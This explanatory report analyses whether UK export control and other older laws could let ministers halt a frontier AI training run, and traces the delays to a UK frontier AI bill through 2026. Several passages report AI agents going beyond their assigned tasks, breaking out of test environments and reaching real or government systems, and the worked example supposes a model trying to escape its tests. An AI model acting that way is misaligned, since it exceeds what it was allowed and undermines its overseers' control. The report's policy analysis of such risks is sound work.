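# UK laws that could stop frontier AI training: export control, investment and emergency powers

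## What would a law have to do to stop a frontier training run?

The United Kingdom has no Act of Parliament written to let ministers halt the training of an artificial intelligence model, and the government has not produced the bill on the most powerful models that it promised in 2024. Ministers do have older powers over exports and company takeovers, and others for use in civil emergencies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Whether an older law could fill that gap depends on how companies train models and where the computers are.

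### What a training run is and what it needs

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, computers feed the model examples (mostly text), compare its predictions with the right answers, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. They repeat this for weeks or months. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its day. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can then use the model, which is called inference, and each use takes far less computing than the training did.

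A frontier training run needs specialised chips in bulk. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), describes thousands of chips running in parallel for extended periods in the evidence annex to its plan for national computing capacity. It estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took between 10 and 100 megawatts of power, and that one Nvidia H100 chip costs up to £36,000. At that price, 20,000 chips would cost £720 million, excluding the building to house them.

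Most training is much smaller than this. DSIT also describes RETFound, a model for diagnosing eye disease that researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital built using 8 to 16 chips for a month. Legally, both projects are "training an AI model". A law that stopped one without affecting the other would need to distinguish them, perhaps by the amount of computation or by what the model can do. None of the older Acts makes this distinction, because they were drafted with other things in mind.

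Machines often break down during a frontier training run, so engineers regularly save a copy of the model's weights and restart from the latest copy after a failure. If the power is cut, the lab therefore loses only the work done since the last save. It can resume training later from that copy, either in the same building or, if it can get the copy out, in another country.

A state could interfere at several points, and they are not equally useful.

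| What the run needs | Who controls it | What interference would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The lab, or a cloud company that rents them out | Prevents a run from starting; a ban on sales comes too late once the chips are in the racks |
| Data centre | The lab, a cloud company or a landlord | Stops the run at once if the operator shuts down the machines |
| Electricity | The local network company and the supplier | Stops the run when backup generation gives out, and may cut off other customers in the building |
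| Staff | The lab | Slows the run, unless engineers abroad can manage it remotely |
| Money | Owners, lenders and customers | Works slowly; a run already paid for can finish |
| Weights | The lab | Keeps the model from spreading, and leaves the run going |

The second row is complicated because the firm that controls a data centre may have no say over the training done there. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing, distinguish buildings that one organisation owns and uses itself from "co-location" sites, where an operator rents space to customers. There are also the cloud companies' huge centres, and centres specialised for AI. An order addressed to a lab is therefore legally different from one addressed to its landlord. In either case, few people need to be on site. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus in Northumberland, with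 room for ten data centres, whose developers expect to create 400 permanent on-site jobs.

A training run can also be spread over several sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and Data Center Dynamics quotes the company as saying that this gives it resilience if one site has power trouble. If a government shut one of those sites, it would affect the run much as a power failure would.

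In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own non-citizen employees, from its newest systems. According to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026), Anthropic had taken two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for all users by that evening. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The order restricted access to finished models, so a lab could in principle obey a similar one and keep training with the staff it could still use. But the case shows how quickly a government can act when it already has a suitable statute and the company is within its territory.

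### Where ministers get the power to give orders

British ministers have no general authority to forbid things. In the *Case of Proclamations* (1611), the judges held that the King could not create a new offence just by announcing it. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the court held that a Secretary of State's warrant gave the King's messengers no right to break into a writer's house and take his papers, because no law authorised such a warrant. The court also rejected "state necessity" as a justification, and it is still not one today. So a minister cannot ban lawful model training just because they think it is dangerous.

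To stop a training run, a minister needs a power granted by an Act of Parliament. Parliament can pass an Act on any subject, and courts cannot quash one. Acts commonly give powers to "the Secretary of State", which in practice means whichever senior minister has the job. These are mainly powers to make regulations or an order, which are law for everyone they cover, or to issue a decision or direction to one named company. In both cases, the minister can do only what the wording of the Act allows.

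A company that objects can ask for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether the minister had the power, used a fair procedure and made a decision that a rational person could have made. The judge does not directly assess whether the model is dangerous. Courts usually defer heavily to ministers on national security, but much less on the meaning of an Act. In the 2000s the government froze the assets of terrorism suspects by orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which allowed whatever was "necessary or expedient" to carry out Security Council decisions. In January 2010, in *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, the Supreme Court quashed the main order. It held that such general words did not authorise so severe an interference with people's rights. About two weeks later, Parliament passed a temporary Act to restore the freezes.

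That case shows that a minister who stretches a vaguely worded old power to cover a training run risks losing in court, even with a good security reason. It also shows that Parliament can pass a missing power quickly when the party leaders agree, so ministers who lack a power today might have it a fortnight into a crisis.

Without an Act, ministers can ask, persuade, offer help or refuse to do business, as anyone can. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was nearing a point at which systems could build themselves without human control. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his practical step was to ask AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and to offer them help from the AI Security Institute (AISI) in evaluating their models. AISI, the government body that tests frontier models, has no power to stop one.

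### Who trains large models in Britain

Nobody is publicly known to be training a frontier model in the UK in late 2026, at least if "frontier" means the scale of the leading American companies. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the UK has no domestic developer of general-purpose models. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued in 2025 that the country should not try to compete in training them.

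Data centre capacity fits that picture. Clark and colleagues put the capacity of all UK data centres, for every purpose from banking to video, at about 2 gigawatts. Using satellite images and permits, the research group Epoch AI estimates that a single AI site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.246 gigawatts. Epoch AI's late-2026 overview covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power, most of them in the United States. The only sites it names elsewhere are in Malaysia, but it gives those as examples, so the overview may also include British sites.

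The best-documented large machine in Britain belongs to the public sector. Isambard-AI, near Bristol, went into full service in July 2025 and ranked eleventh among the world's supercomputers, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025). Hazell (2026), writing in *UK Sovereign AI* for the centre that runs it, counts 5,400 Nvidia "superchips". Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which is more than a hundred times Isambard-AI's capacity even if each Bristol chip is worth two H100s. DSIT says 0.2 gigawatts would be 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn, its Cambridge counterpart of 2025, so the pair has a capacity of about 10 megawatts, the bottom of the range for training GPT-4.

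Cosine, a London start-up, is using Isambard-AI to train a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, which Hazell describes as a frontier model due in late 2026. According to techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, it was still in development at the end of October. "Frontier" is its backers' word, and on a machine of this size it probably means "good at its speciality". Cosine's chief executive said, in a quotation published by NVIDIA, that "Access to Isambard enables the project, full stop." A government that wanted to stop the run would presumably start with the terms on which it lends out the computer, and might not need to use a statute at all.

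Private capacity is coming more slowly than ministers hoped. At Loughton in Essex, the British firm Nscale planned a 50-megawatt site with 23,040 Nvidia chips and Microsoft as its main tenant. Microsoft has withdrawn because the grid operator cannot supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. Another company, Nebius, plans to reach 65 megawatts in the UK by 2027, according to Hazell. Government plans are much larger. Clark and colleagues report five "AI Growth Zones", places able to support data centres of over 500 megawatts, and an official estimate that the country will need 6 gigawatts by 2030. The UK government says it wants these zones to handle training as well as inference. Official policy therefore invites foreign labs to run frontier-scale jobs in England, though no one has done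 so yet.

Google DeepMind is a frontier lab with headquarters in London and an American parent company. Outsiders know less about where its computers are. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026) describes a site in Iowa with 237 megawatts of computing power and an estimated cost of $9.0 billion, "possibly used by Google DeepMind", but marks that link as speculative. DSIT notes that training generally tolerates round-trip delays of over 100 milliseconds between user and machine, so a researcher in London can direct chips in Iowa.

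When a lab has its company in London and its machines in Iowa, UK law covers the company, its directors and staff, and any weights it stores in the UK. In theory an Act could make it an offence for the London staff to work on the run, but the government could not use it to send anyone into the building in Iowa, and the parent company could hand the job to its American employees. When the lab is foreign and the machines are in England, UK law covers the building, the chips, the power supply and whoever is on site, but the owners and any copies of the weights they keep abroad are mostly outside its reach. National league tables don't show where the machines are. Poleg's 2026 chart, drawn from Epoch AI's database, shows the United States and China with nearly all of the world's frontier training compute, but it sorts models by the countries associated with their developers, not by the location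 of the chips.

### The example run

To compare the laws fairly, we can apply each to the same case. Suppose a foreign-owned lab has rented a data centre in England and is 40 days into a 100-day training run that draws 100 megawatts, about a twentieth of the country's data centre capacity. The lab is breaking no law, and it has refused ministers' request to stop.

In version A, tests on a saved copy of the model show signs of danger. For example, the model may help with weapons or try to get out of its test environment. No one has been harmed.

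In version B, agents built on the unfinished model (programs that use it to act on other computers without step-by-step instructions) are disrupting hospitals and payment systems. Parts of this have already happened. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the government was treating a November 2026 cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled, though investigators had not established who was responsible. Stopping the training run would not stop the agents in version B, because they work from saved copies of the model, possibly on other machines. A minister would therefore have to explain why the training itself had to end.

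In version C, the lab has done nothing alarming, but its owners are selling it to a foreign buyer, or its engineers are about to send the partly trained weights abroad.

### Four tests for every law

1. **Does the law cover the activity?** In the example, that means computation inside England by a company using equipment it already has. Many powers concern something next to this, such as a shipment, a sale or a service to the public.
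2. **What must happen before ministers can use it?** Some powers need an emergency, some a transaction, some a breach of a rule. Version A is the hard one, because the only event is a test result.
3. **How fast does it act?** The lab has 60 days of computing left. A procedure that takes three months ends after the model is finished. The lab also has good reason to go to court and ask a judge to suspend any order in the meantime: at the Iowa site's cost per megawatt, its data centre would be worth about $3.8 billion, or some $2 million for each idle day if the owner writes it off over five years.
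4. **How long does it last?** The lab still has its copy from day 40. If an order lapses after three weeks and nothing replaces it, the run finishes on day 121 instead of day 100.

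## Why does the UK still have no frontier AI Act?

Before it won the general election of July 2024, Labour promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models. The previous Conservative government had considered the question and put it off. In an October 2023 speech, covered in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak accepted that AI might help people build chemical or biological weapons, and that in an extreme case humans might lose control of it. He still refused to rush into regulation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. He had put £100 million into a government taskforce to study the models, and that taskforce grew into AISI.

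### A bill with a moving date

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the pledge and urges the party to keep it. A month after the manifesto, the government set out its plans for the new session of Parliament in the King's Speech, which ministers write. *AI*, a summary of the bill's history by the charity Glitch, quotes the speech as saying the government would legislate "to place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The wording was cautious, and the list of some 40 bills that ministers published alongside the speech included no AI bill.

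Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the first real description of the bill in November 2024. He said it would come within the next year, turn the labs' voluntary agreements with the government into legal duties, and move AISI to arm's length from ministers.

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. In February the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but now did not expect it before the summer, because they wanted to stay in step with the new US administration. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next King's Speech. Copyright was hard to add because writers, musicians and film companies were fighting the government over whether AI companies could train on their work without permission. According to Mondaq,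 which publishes law firms' commentary, that dispute dominated the last stages of a separate data bill.

The AI bill's date kept slipping. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, passed on a rumour that even the consultation had moved "into the new year". The witness also thought the bill's scope, which the government described as "tomorrow's models, not today's", was too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy, warned that the comprehensive bill might not appear until mid-2026. More than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules in a campaign run by the pressure group Control AI. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, the technology department replied that the country already regulated AI and that its framework could keep pace.

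In 2026 ministers stopped talking about a date. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told an MP in February that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with medical AI, the financial regulator deals with AI in banks, and so on. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan also told MPs while in that post that the government was promoting responsible AI development through AISI, a commercial industry of AI auditors and regulation at the point of use. Another King's Speech opened a new session of Parliament in May, without an AI bill. Glitch notes that the government instead announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, to make regulators give more weight to economic growth.

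The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Keir Starmer's government had been working on requiring labs to submit their models for testing before release, but that the work had lapsed.

### The change of Prime Minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had spent two years on the promised bill. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. AI policy gained a more senior minister when Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office as Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with a seat at the Cabinet table.

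Over the summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself went outside their assigned tasks and reached real systems. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the new minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Three days later, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament a long written answer on the government's behalf, *Artificial intelligence update*. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team to respond to incidents caused by autonomous AI. He pointed to advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, and to the Cyber Bill, which sets security duties for essential services. He did not mention a frontier AI bill, even as a future plan.

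Narayan's account of the incidents also suggests a gap in point-of-use regulation. He wrote that they all "arose in testing or development environments". None of the models was being used by a hospital or a bank at the time, so no sector regulator was responsible for what the agents were doing. He argued that existing best practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and he may be right, but no UK law requires a lab to follow it while developing a model.

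For the rest of the autumn, ministers kept the option of legislating open without taking it up. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went a little further in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October: "We will use every power at our disposal. We will legislate wherever necessary." The accompanying package included "examining stronger legal protections", according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

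*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the published speech, opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Narayan said that Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because nobody enforced them, so the lesson was to build expert institutions as well as pass laws. That's a fair reading of the history, but the inspectorate is an awkward precedent for AISI because an Act of Parliament created the first four inspectors' posts and gave them the right to enter mills. AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no right of entry.

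### What would each version have done to a training run?

No UK government has ever published a draft bill, so the only evidence of its contents is speeches and leaks. The 2024 promises covered companies that "develop" powerful models, which includes training them, but did not specify what duties those companies would have. A duty to file an annual safety report would have satisfied the wording of the King's Speech.

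Kyle's version might have gone furthest, depending on which voluntary agreements he meant. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set their own limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. If the bill had made that promise binding, a lab that trained past its limits would have been breaking the law, and a court or regulator might have been able to stop it, though labs would still have set the limits themselves. But Kyle was talking mainly about the agreements under which labs let AISI test their models. By June 2025 the Guardian was describing the original bill as requiring companies to hand over models for testing, and the work that lapsed under Starmer was also about testing.

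Under a testing bill of that kind, the lab in version A of the example run would have given AISI its saved copy from day 40. Even if the testers had found that the model gives real help with weapons and reported it, the lab would have met its legal duty and could have continued training on day 41. A stricter bill could have banned release until the model passed its tests, but the lab could still have finished the run on day 100, kept the model for its own engineers and used it to help build the next one. To stop the run, the bill would also have needed to include a power to order a halt and to specify whether that order could go to the data centre's landlord as well as to the lab.

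There was still a reasonable case for choosing testing. Most frontier models are trained abroad, where a British ban on training would have little effect. A testing requirement for models sold in Britain would cover any lab that wants British customers, wherever it trains. A testing bill would therefore have covered far more models than a power to halt training in England, though it would not have halted any training.

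The "comprehensive" bill is the vaguest. It covered both copyright and safety, but nothing public shows that it included a power over training. Others have since asked for more than ministers offered. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026 called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for AISI. If a lab needed a licence before it could start a run, ministers or a regulator could stop the run by suspending the licence. If it needed one only to sell the model, the problem on day 41 would be the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also went beyond testing in a November essay on AI legislation. His principles included measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK.

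### Was it reasonable to wait?

One argument against a UK Act is that it could antagonise the United States, where most of the leading labs are based and the government is hostile to AI rules. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI depends on American companies choosing to show it their models. If Britain annoyed those companies or their government, it could lose that access and perhaps the models as well.

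Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, which raised fears that new models would stay under US control. Supporters of a bill can cite this as a result of voluntary testing, while opponents can reply that a lab willing to skip a voluntary test might respond to a compulsory one by avoiding Britain. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the US government, according to WAM. AISI can therefore get access without a law, at least while the US government is willing to help.

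This argument is much weaker against a power to halt training in England, which would not affect a lab in Iowa. Only labs that chose to train in Britain would have anything to lose, so the objection becomes one about growth. A company deciding where to put a £10 billion campus may avoid a country whose ministers can switch it off, which is a real drawback for a government trying to attract those campuses. The size of that drawback depends on how narrow the power would be, and nobody has published a draft for investors to react to.

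Ministers have also said that no gap exists. At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Narayan claimed that Britain had already, in effect, banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. He said that the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put the claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on other people's work without permission may infringe their copyright, but this is unlikely to be a crime, and normally the owners would sue. A developer can train lawfully on licensed material or its own.

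Copyright would be little use to a minister even if the lab had infringed it, because the right to sue belongs to authors and publishers, who might settle for money while the run continued. Evidence can also be hard to get. Breese notes that the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, over the training of its image generator but dropped that part of the claim by trial, accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. The AI Growth Zones are meant to end the shortage of electricity and data centres, so Narayan's argument would weaken as that policy succeeded.

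A better argument for waiting, which ministers have hardly used, is that Parliament can legislate very fast, as it did when it restored the terrorist asset freezes in 2010, and that a law written in 2024, when few people were thinking about agents that coordinate by the hundred, might have targeted the wrong thing. But the 2010 Act was quick to write because it restored orders that officials had already drafted and used. A power over training would need a definition of the runs it covers, someone able to check that a run had stopped, and a rule about saved copies of the weights. These would be much harder to work out in a fortnight during a crisis, with the lab's lawyers looking for mistakes.

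The Joint Committee on Human Rights opposed waiting. On 14 September 2026 it published a report calling for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, because of what it called the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP quoted by Mondaq in connection with the report, said that no country, including the UK, had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". Sobel has also introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence. The committee's inquiry was broad and took evidence on AI in welfare, policing, migration and the workplace, where the harm comes from decisions about individual people. A bill that dealt well with those harms could still give ministers no way to halt a training run.

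Governments are expected to answer committee reports within two months, so this response was due by mid-November. The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group, which had given evidence to the inquiry, has since joined others in writing to the Prime Minister to complain.

### The position in December 2026

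Burnham came to AI late. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged that it had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. By 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs, he had to deal with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and had received a letter from his own experts.

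AISI's two directors had written to him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and the government published the letter on the day of the hearing. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the prospect of this happening with no human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. These passages come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, which mentions no request for a new law.

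The warning is directly relevant to training. If the danger is that models will build better models inside a lab, it can arise before anything goes on sale. Neither regulation at the point of use nor testing before release is aimed at that stage.

Burnham's response was mostly diplomatic. The UK chairs the G20 in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. Downing Street lists the four guardrails he has in mind: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should benefit. The first comes closest to a power to stop a training run, but Downing Street does not explain who would step in, or under what law. AISI is to publish proposals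 for international standards before the G20's December 2026 meeting in Miami.

At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee, a group of ministers who settle policy between departments, could agree to bring in a bill but cannot give orders to a company. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The only legislation in the Downing Street account is the Cyber Bill. Burnham said the government will pass it with an amendment that commits the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services.

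None of these announcements includes a promise of a frontier AI Act, and the compact would not replace one. In the UK, even a signed treaty gives ministers no new powers over companies until Parliament passes an Act to implement it, and the compact may be a political statement with less force than a treaty. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit before acting. If it waited, a lab that began training the day after his evidence could finish three 100-day runs before the leaders met.

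Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027, but a government can legally introduce a bill at any point in a session, even if the speech did not mention it.

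## Can export controls stop training that stays inside the UK?

The UK has no frontier AI Act, so a minister who wanted to stop the example run would have to look to older laws, and export control is a natural place to start. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens inside the US. That is presumably how the US Commerce Department could bar Anthropic's non-citizen staff from the company's newest models in June 2026.

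Britain's equivalent is the Export Control Act 2002, which a minister can use without an emergency or a company takeover. An order under it can take effect on the day the minister signs it, last indefinitely, and carry a prison sentence of up to ten years. But almost every power in the Act depends on something leaving the country or someone using it abroad, and a lab training a model in England need not send anything abroad until the run is over.

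Before the Export Control Act 2002, ministers had broader powers under the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939, passed as a temporary wartime measure. They could control exports of any goods, and the Act did not list acceptable reasons. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who investigated exports of defence equipment to Iraq, criticised the breadth of this power in 1996, along with the lack of parliamentary scrutiny of the orders. The government's explanatory notes to the 2002 Act trace it to his report. This history would make it harder for ministers to persuade a court to read the 2002 Act broadly, because Parliament passed it partly to restrict a power that was too loose.

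### Four kinds of control

The Act bans nothing itself but lets the Secretary of State make control orders, which can ban an activity or require a licence for it.

| Power | What an order can control | Connection with another country |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: goods | Taking goods out of the UK | The goods must leave |
| Section 2: technology | Passing on information by any means, including speech | The information must leave, or one of three narrower conditions must apply |
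| Section 3: technical assistance | Services connected with making or using goods or technology | Someone must provide the help outside the UK |
| Section 4: trade | Buying, selling, hiring, lending or moving goods, or arranging for others to do so | None in the definition, but the control must correspond to or be connected with an export or transfer control |

Section 2 reaches furthest into the country. Its definition of technology takes in any information that could help someone make or use goods or software, or carry out an activity "of any other kind whatsoever". Model weights fit that easily, and so do training code, datasets and a phone call about how the run is going. The limits concern where the information travels:

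- From the UK to another country, ministers can control any transfer.
- Between two places abroad, they can control it only if a "United Kingdom person" makes the transfer or has control of it.
- Between two people or places inside the UK, they can control it only if there is reason to believe that someone may use the technology outside the UK.
- From abroad into the UK, both of those conditions must apply: a United Kingdom person behind the transfer, and reason to believe in possible use abroad.

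A United Kingdom person is, broadly, a British national or an organisation incorporated in the UK. This includes the London subsidiary of an American lab but not its Californian parent. Ministers could therefore control what the subsidiary sends to a data centre in England, if the lab might also use it elsewhere, but not what the parent's engineers send there from California.

Section 3 has no extension of this kind. Its definition of technical assistance covers any service that could help someone develop, produce or use goods or technology, which is wide enough to include running a data centre. But ministers can control only the provision of that help outside the UK. An engineer in London could break such a control by helping a project abroad or arranging for someone else to help it, but not by helping an English company at a data centre in Essex.

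Section 4 looks more promising because its definition of trade doesn't mention the border. Read alone, the definition would let ministers ban one English company from selling chips to another or hiring them out, which matters when a lab rents its equipment. However, ministers may use the section only for controls that correspond to, or are connected with, export or transfer controls. The explanatory notes show that in 2002 the government had in mind overseas deals in military and paramilitary equipment, and in goods under an arms embargo.

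### Permitted purposes and the twelve-month exception

Parliament wrote section 5 in response to Scott's complaint about purposes. Ministers can impose a lasting control to carry out an international obligation, or because the item belongs to a category in the Act's Schedule. Some categories are simple, such as military equipment and, for exports, objects of cultural interest. The category that matters for AI covers anything whose export, transfer or use is "capable of having" certain consequences, including harm to the national security of the UK or a friendly state, instability or repression abroad, help with weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism or serious crime anywhere.

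When making the order, the Secretary of State decides whether an item is capable of having such a consequence. Frontier models could easily meet this test. If tests on the saved copy in version A show that it gives real help with a biological weapon, the weights are capable of assisting a weapons programme, whatever the lab intends. A model that is good at breaking into computers would qualify under serious crime.

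Section 6 also lets ministers make a control order without relying on any of the section 5 purposes, provided the order expires within 12 months. An ordinary control order stands unless either House votes to annul it, but a twelve-month order lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. Recesses of more than four days don't count towards the 40. An order made on day 40 of the example run would lapse around day 80 if Parliament did nothing, but could outlast the run if both Houses approved it.

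This exception removes the restriction on purposes but leaves the definitions in sections 1 to 4 unchanged. A minister could use a twelve-month order to control transfers of weights for a reason not listed in the Schedule, but the order would still have to control transfers. The minister can also rewrite the Schedule if both Houses first approve a draft, but that could add only reasons for a control and not new kinds of activity to control.

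Section 8 protects three activities: communicating information in the ordinary course of scientific research, making information generally available to the public, and passing on information that is already generally available. An order may interfere with them only as far as is necessary. The Secretary of State makes that judgment too, considering the reasons for the control and the need to respect the freedom to carry on these activities.

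Under section 8, a lab that posts its weights on the internet for anyone to download can argue that it is making information available to the public, which the section protects. A lab that emails its weights to one partner in France has no special protection, even though posting them spreads the model much further and no one can reverse it. A minister could probably show that a ban was necessary for a model that helps with weapons, but would need the evidence ready when making the order. Section 8 would not protect training itself, because it concerns communication.

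### What the lists cover in late 2026

Ministers have used the Act mainly through the Export Control Order 2008, which works alongside an EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. The regulation covers dual-use items, which can be used for both civil and military purposes. Schedule 3 of the Order and Annex I of the regulation list the dual-use goods, software and technology that people need a licence to export. Ministers introduced a new general licence in June 2026, but National Law Review noted that it changed how permissions are packaged without changing the scope of control.

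The UK added advanced chips to its own export control list in 2024 with *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, which prohibited unlicensed exports of a group of electronics "to any destination", including allies. In December 2025 ministers moved the entries to Annex I and gave them new codes, so that the rules in Great Britain would match the EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland. The table shows the entries closest to AI from *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice to exporters from the Export Control Joint Unit, the government office that handles licences.

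| Code since 16 December 2025 | Earlier code | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 3A501a16 | PL9013a4 | Advanced chips |
| 4A507 | PL9014a2 | Computers and related equipment containing advanced chips |
| 3B501k | PL9013a2 | Dry etching equipment, which cuts patterns into silicon |
| 3B501l | PL9013a7 | Masks and reticles for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns |
| 3B501.f | New | Lithography equipment |
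| 3B501.n | New | Equipment for depositing layers of material on chips |
| 3B503 | PL9013a3 | Scanning electron microscopes |
| 3D507 | PL9013c3 | Software for extracting data from chip layout files |
| 3E505 | PL9013d2 | Know-how for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a recent design |

The notice describes each item only briefly, and Annex I gives the performance figures that separate advanced chips from ordinary ones. American rules on similar chips use a score called total processing performance. Their main threshold is 4,800, and an Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000. The exact British threshold doesn't matter for a training run inside England, because exporting a chip above it requires a licence but using the chip there doesn't.

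No entry in the notice mentions the weights of an AI model. Writing one would not be very difficult, because the lists already use technical measurements to define what is controlled. Under the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, whether a real-time oscilloscope needs a licence depends on its frequency range and noise level. An entry for weights could use the amount of computation used in training. The Biden administration wrote such a rule in January 2025, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

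An existing entry might still cover some weights. The military list defines technology as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using something, and this information can take the form of models or algorithms. An entry limited to "required" technology covers just the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. A model trained specifically to design a listed missile component might qualify. A general model that has learned some missile engineering among many other subjects probably would not, because nobody needs those particular weights to build the missile.

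End-use controls can require a licence for unlisted items because of what someone plans to do with them. The Export Control Order 2008 has several for "WMD purposes", which cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, but not cyberattacks. An exporter with grounds to suspect a WMD purpose must make enquiries and satisfy itself that the suspicion is wrong before exporting. For some transfers, a minister can also trigger the control by telling the sender that the item may be intended for such a purpose.

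The dual-use regulation similarly controls unlisted items for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and the UK has applied this control to China since 2022. Separate end-use controls under sanctions law took effect on 13 May 2026, according to Skadden's *UK Introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026).

Only one of these controls applies to transfers wholly inside the UK. Under article 10 of the Export Control Order 2008, nobody may pass software or technology to another person or place in the UK if they know, or a minister has told them, that it is meant both for WMD purposes and for use abroad. The article bans the transfer but not work on the item. It would stop a Cambridge lab from giving its weights to a London front company for a foreign weapons programme, but it would not stop the lab from training.

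### Applying the Act to the example run

In version A, the lab has a worrying test result and nothing has left the building. The result might justify an export control on the weights, but export controls do not forbid computation. The WMD end-use controls don't help either, because they depend on whether someone intends to use an item for a weapon, not just on whether the item could help with one.

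The Act could still be of some use in version A. A control order may require people to keep records and give information to officials, so ministers could require a licence for frontier weights and use the same order to make labs report any transfers. This wouldn't stop anyone from training, but it would give the government some idea of which companies hold such weights in Britain and where they send them, which is more than AISI can demand today.

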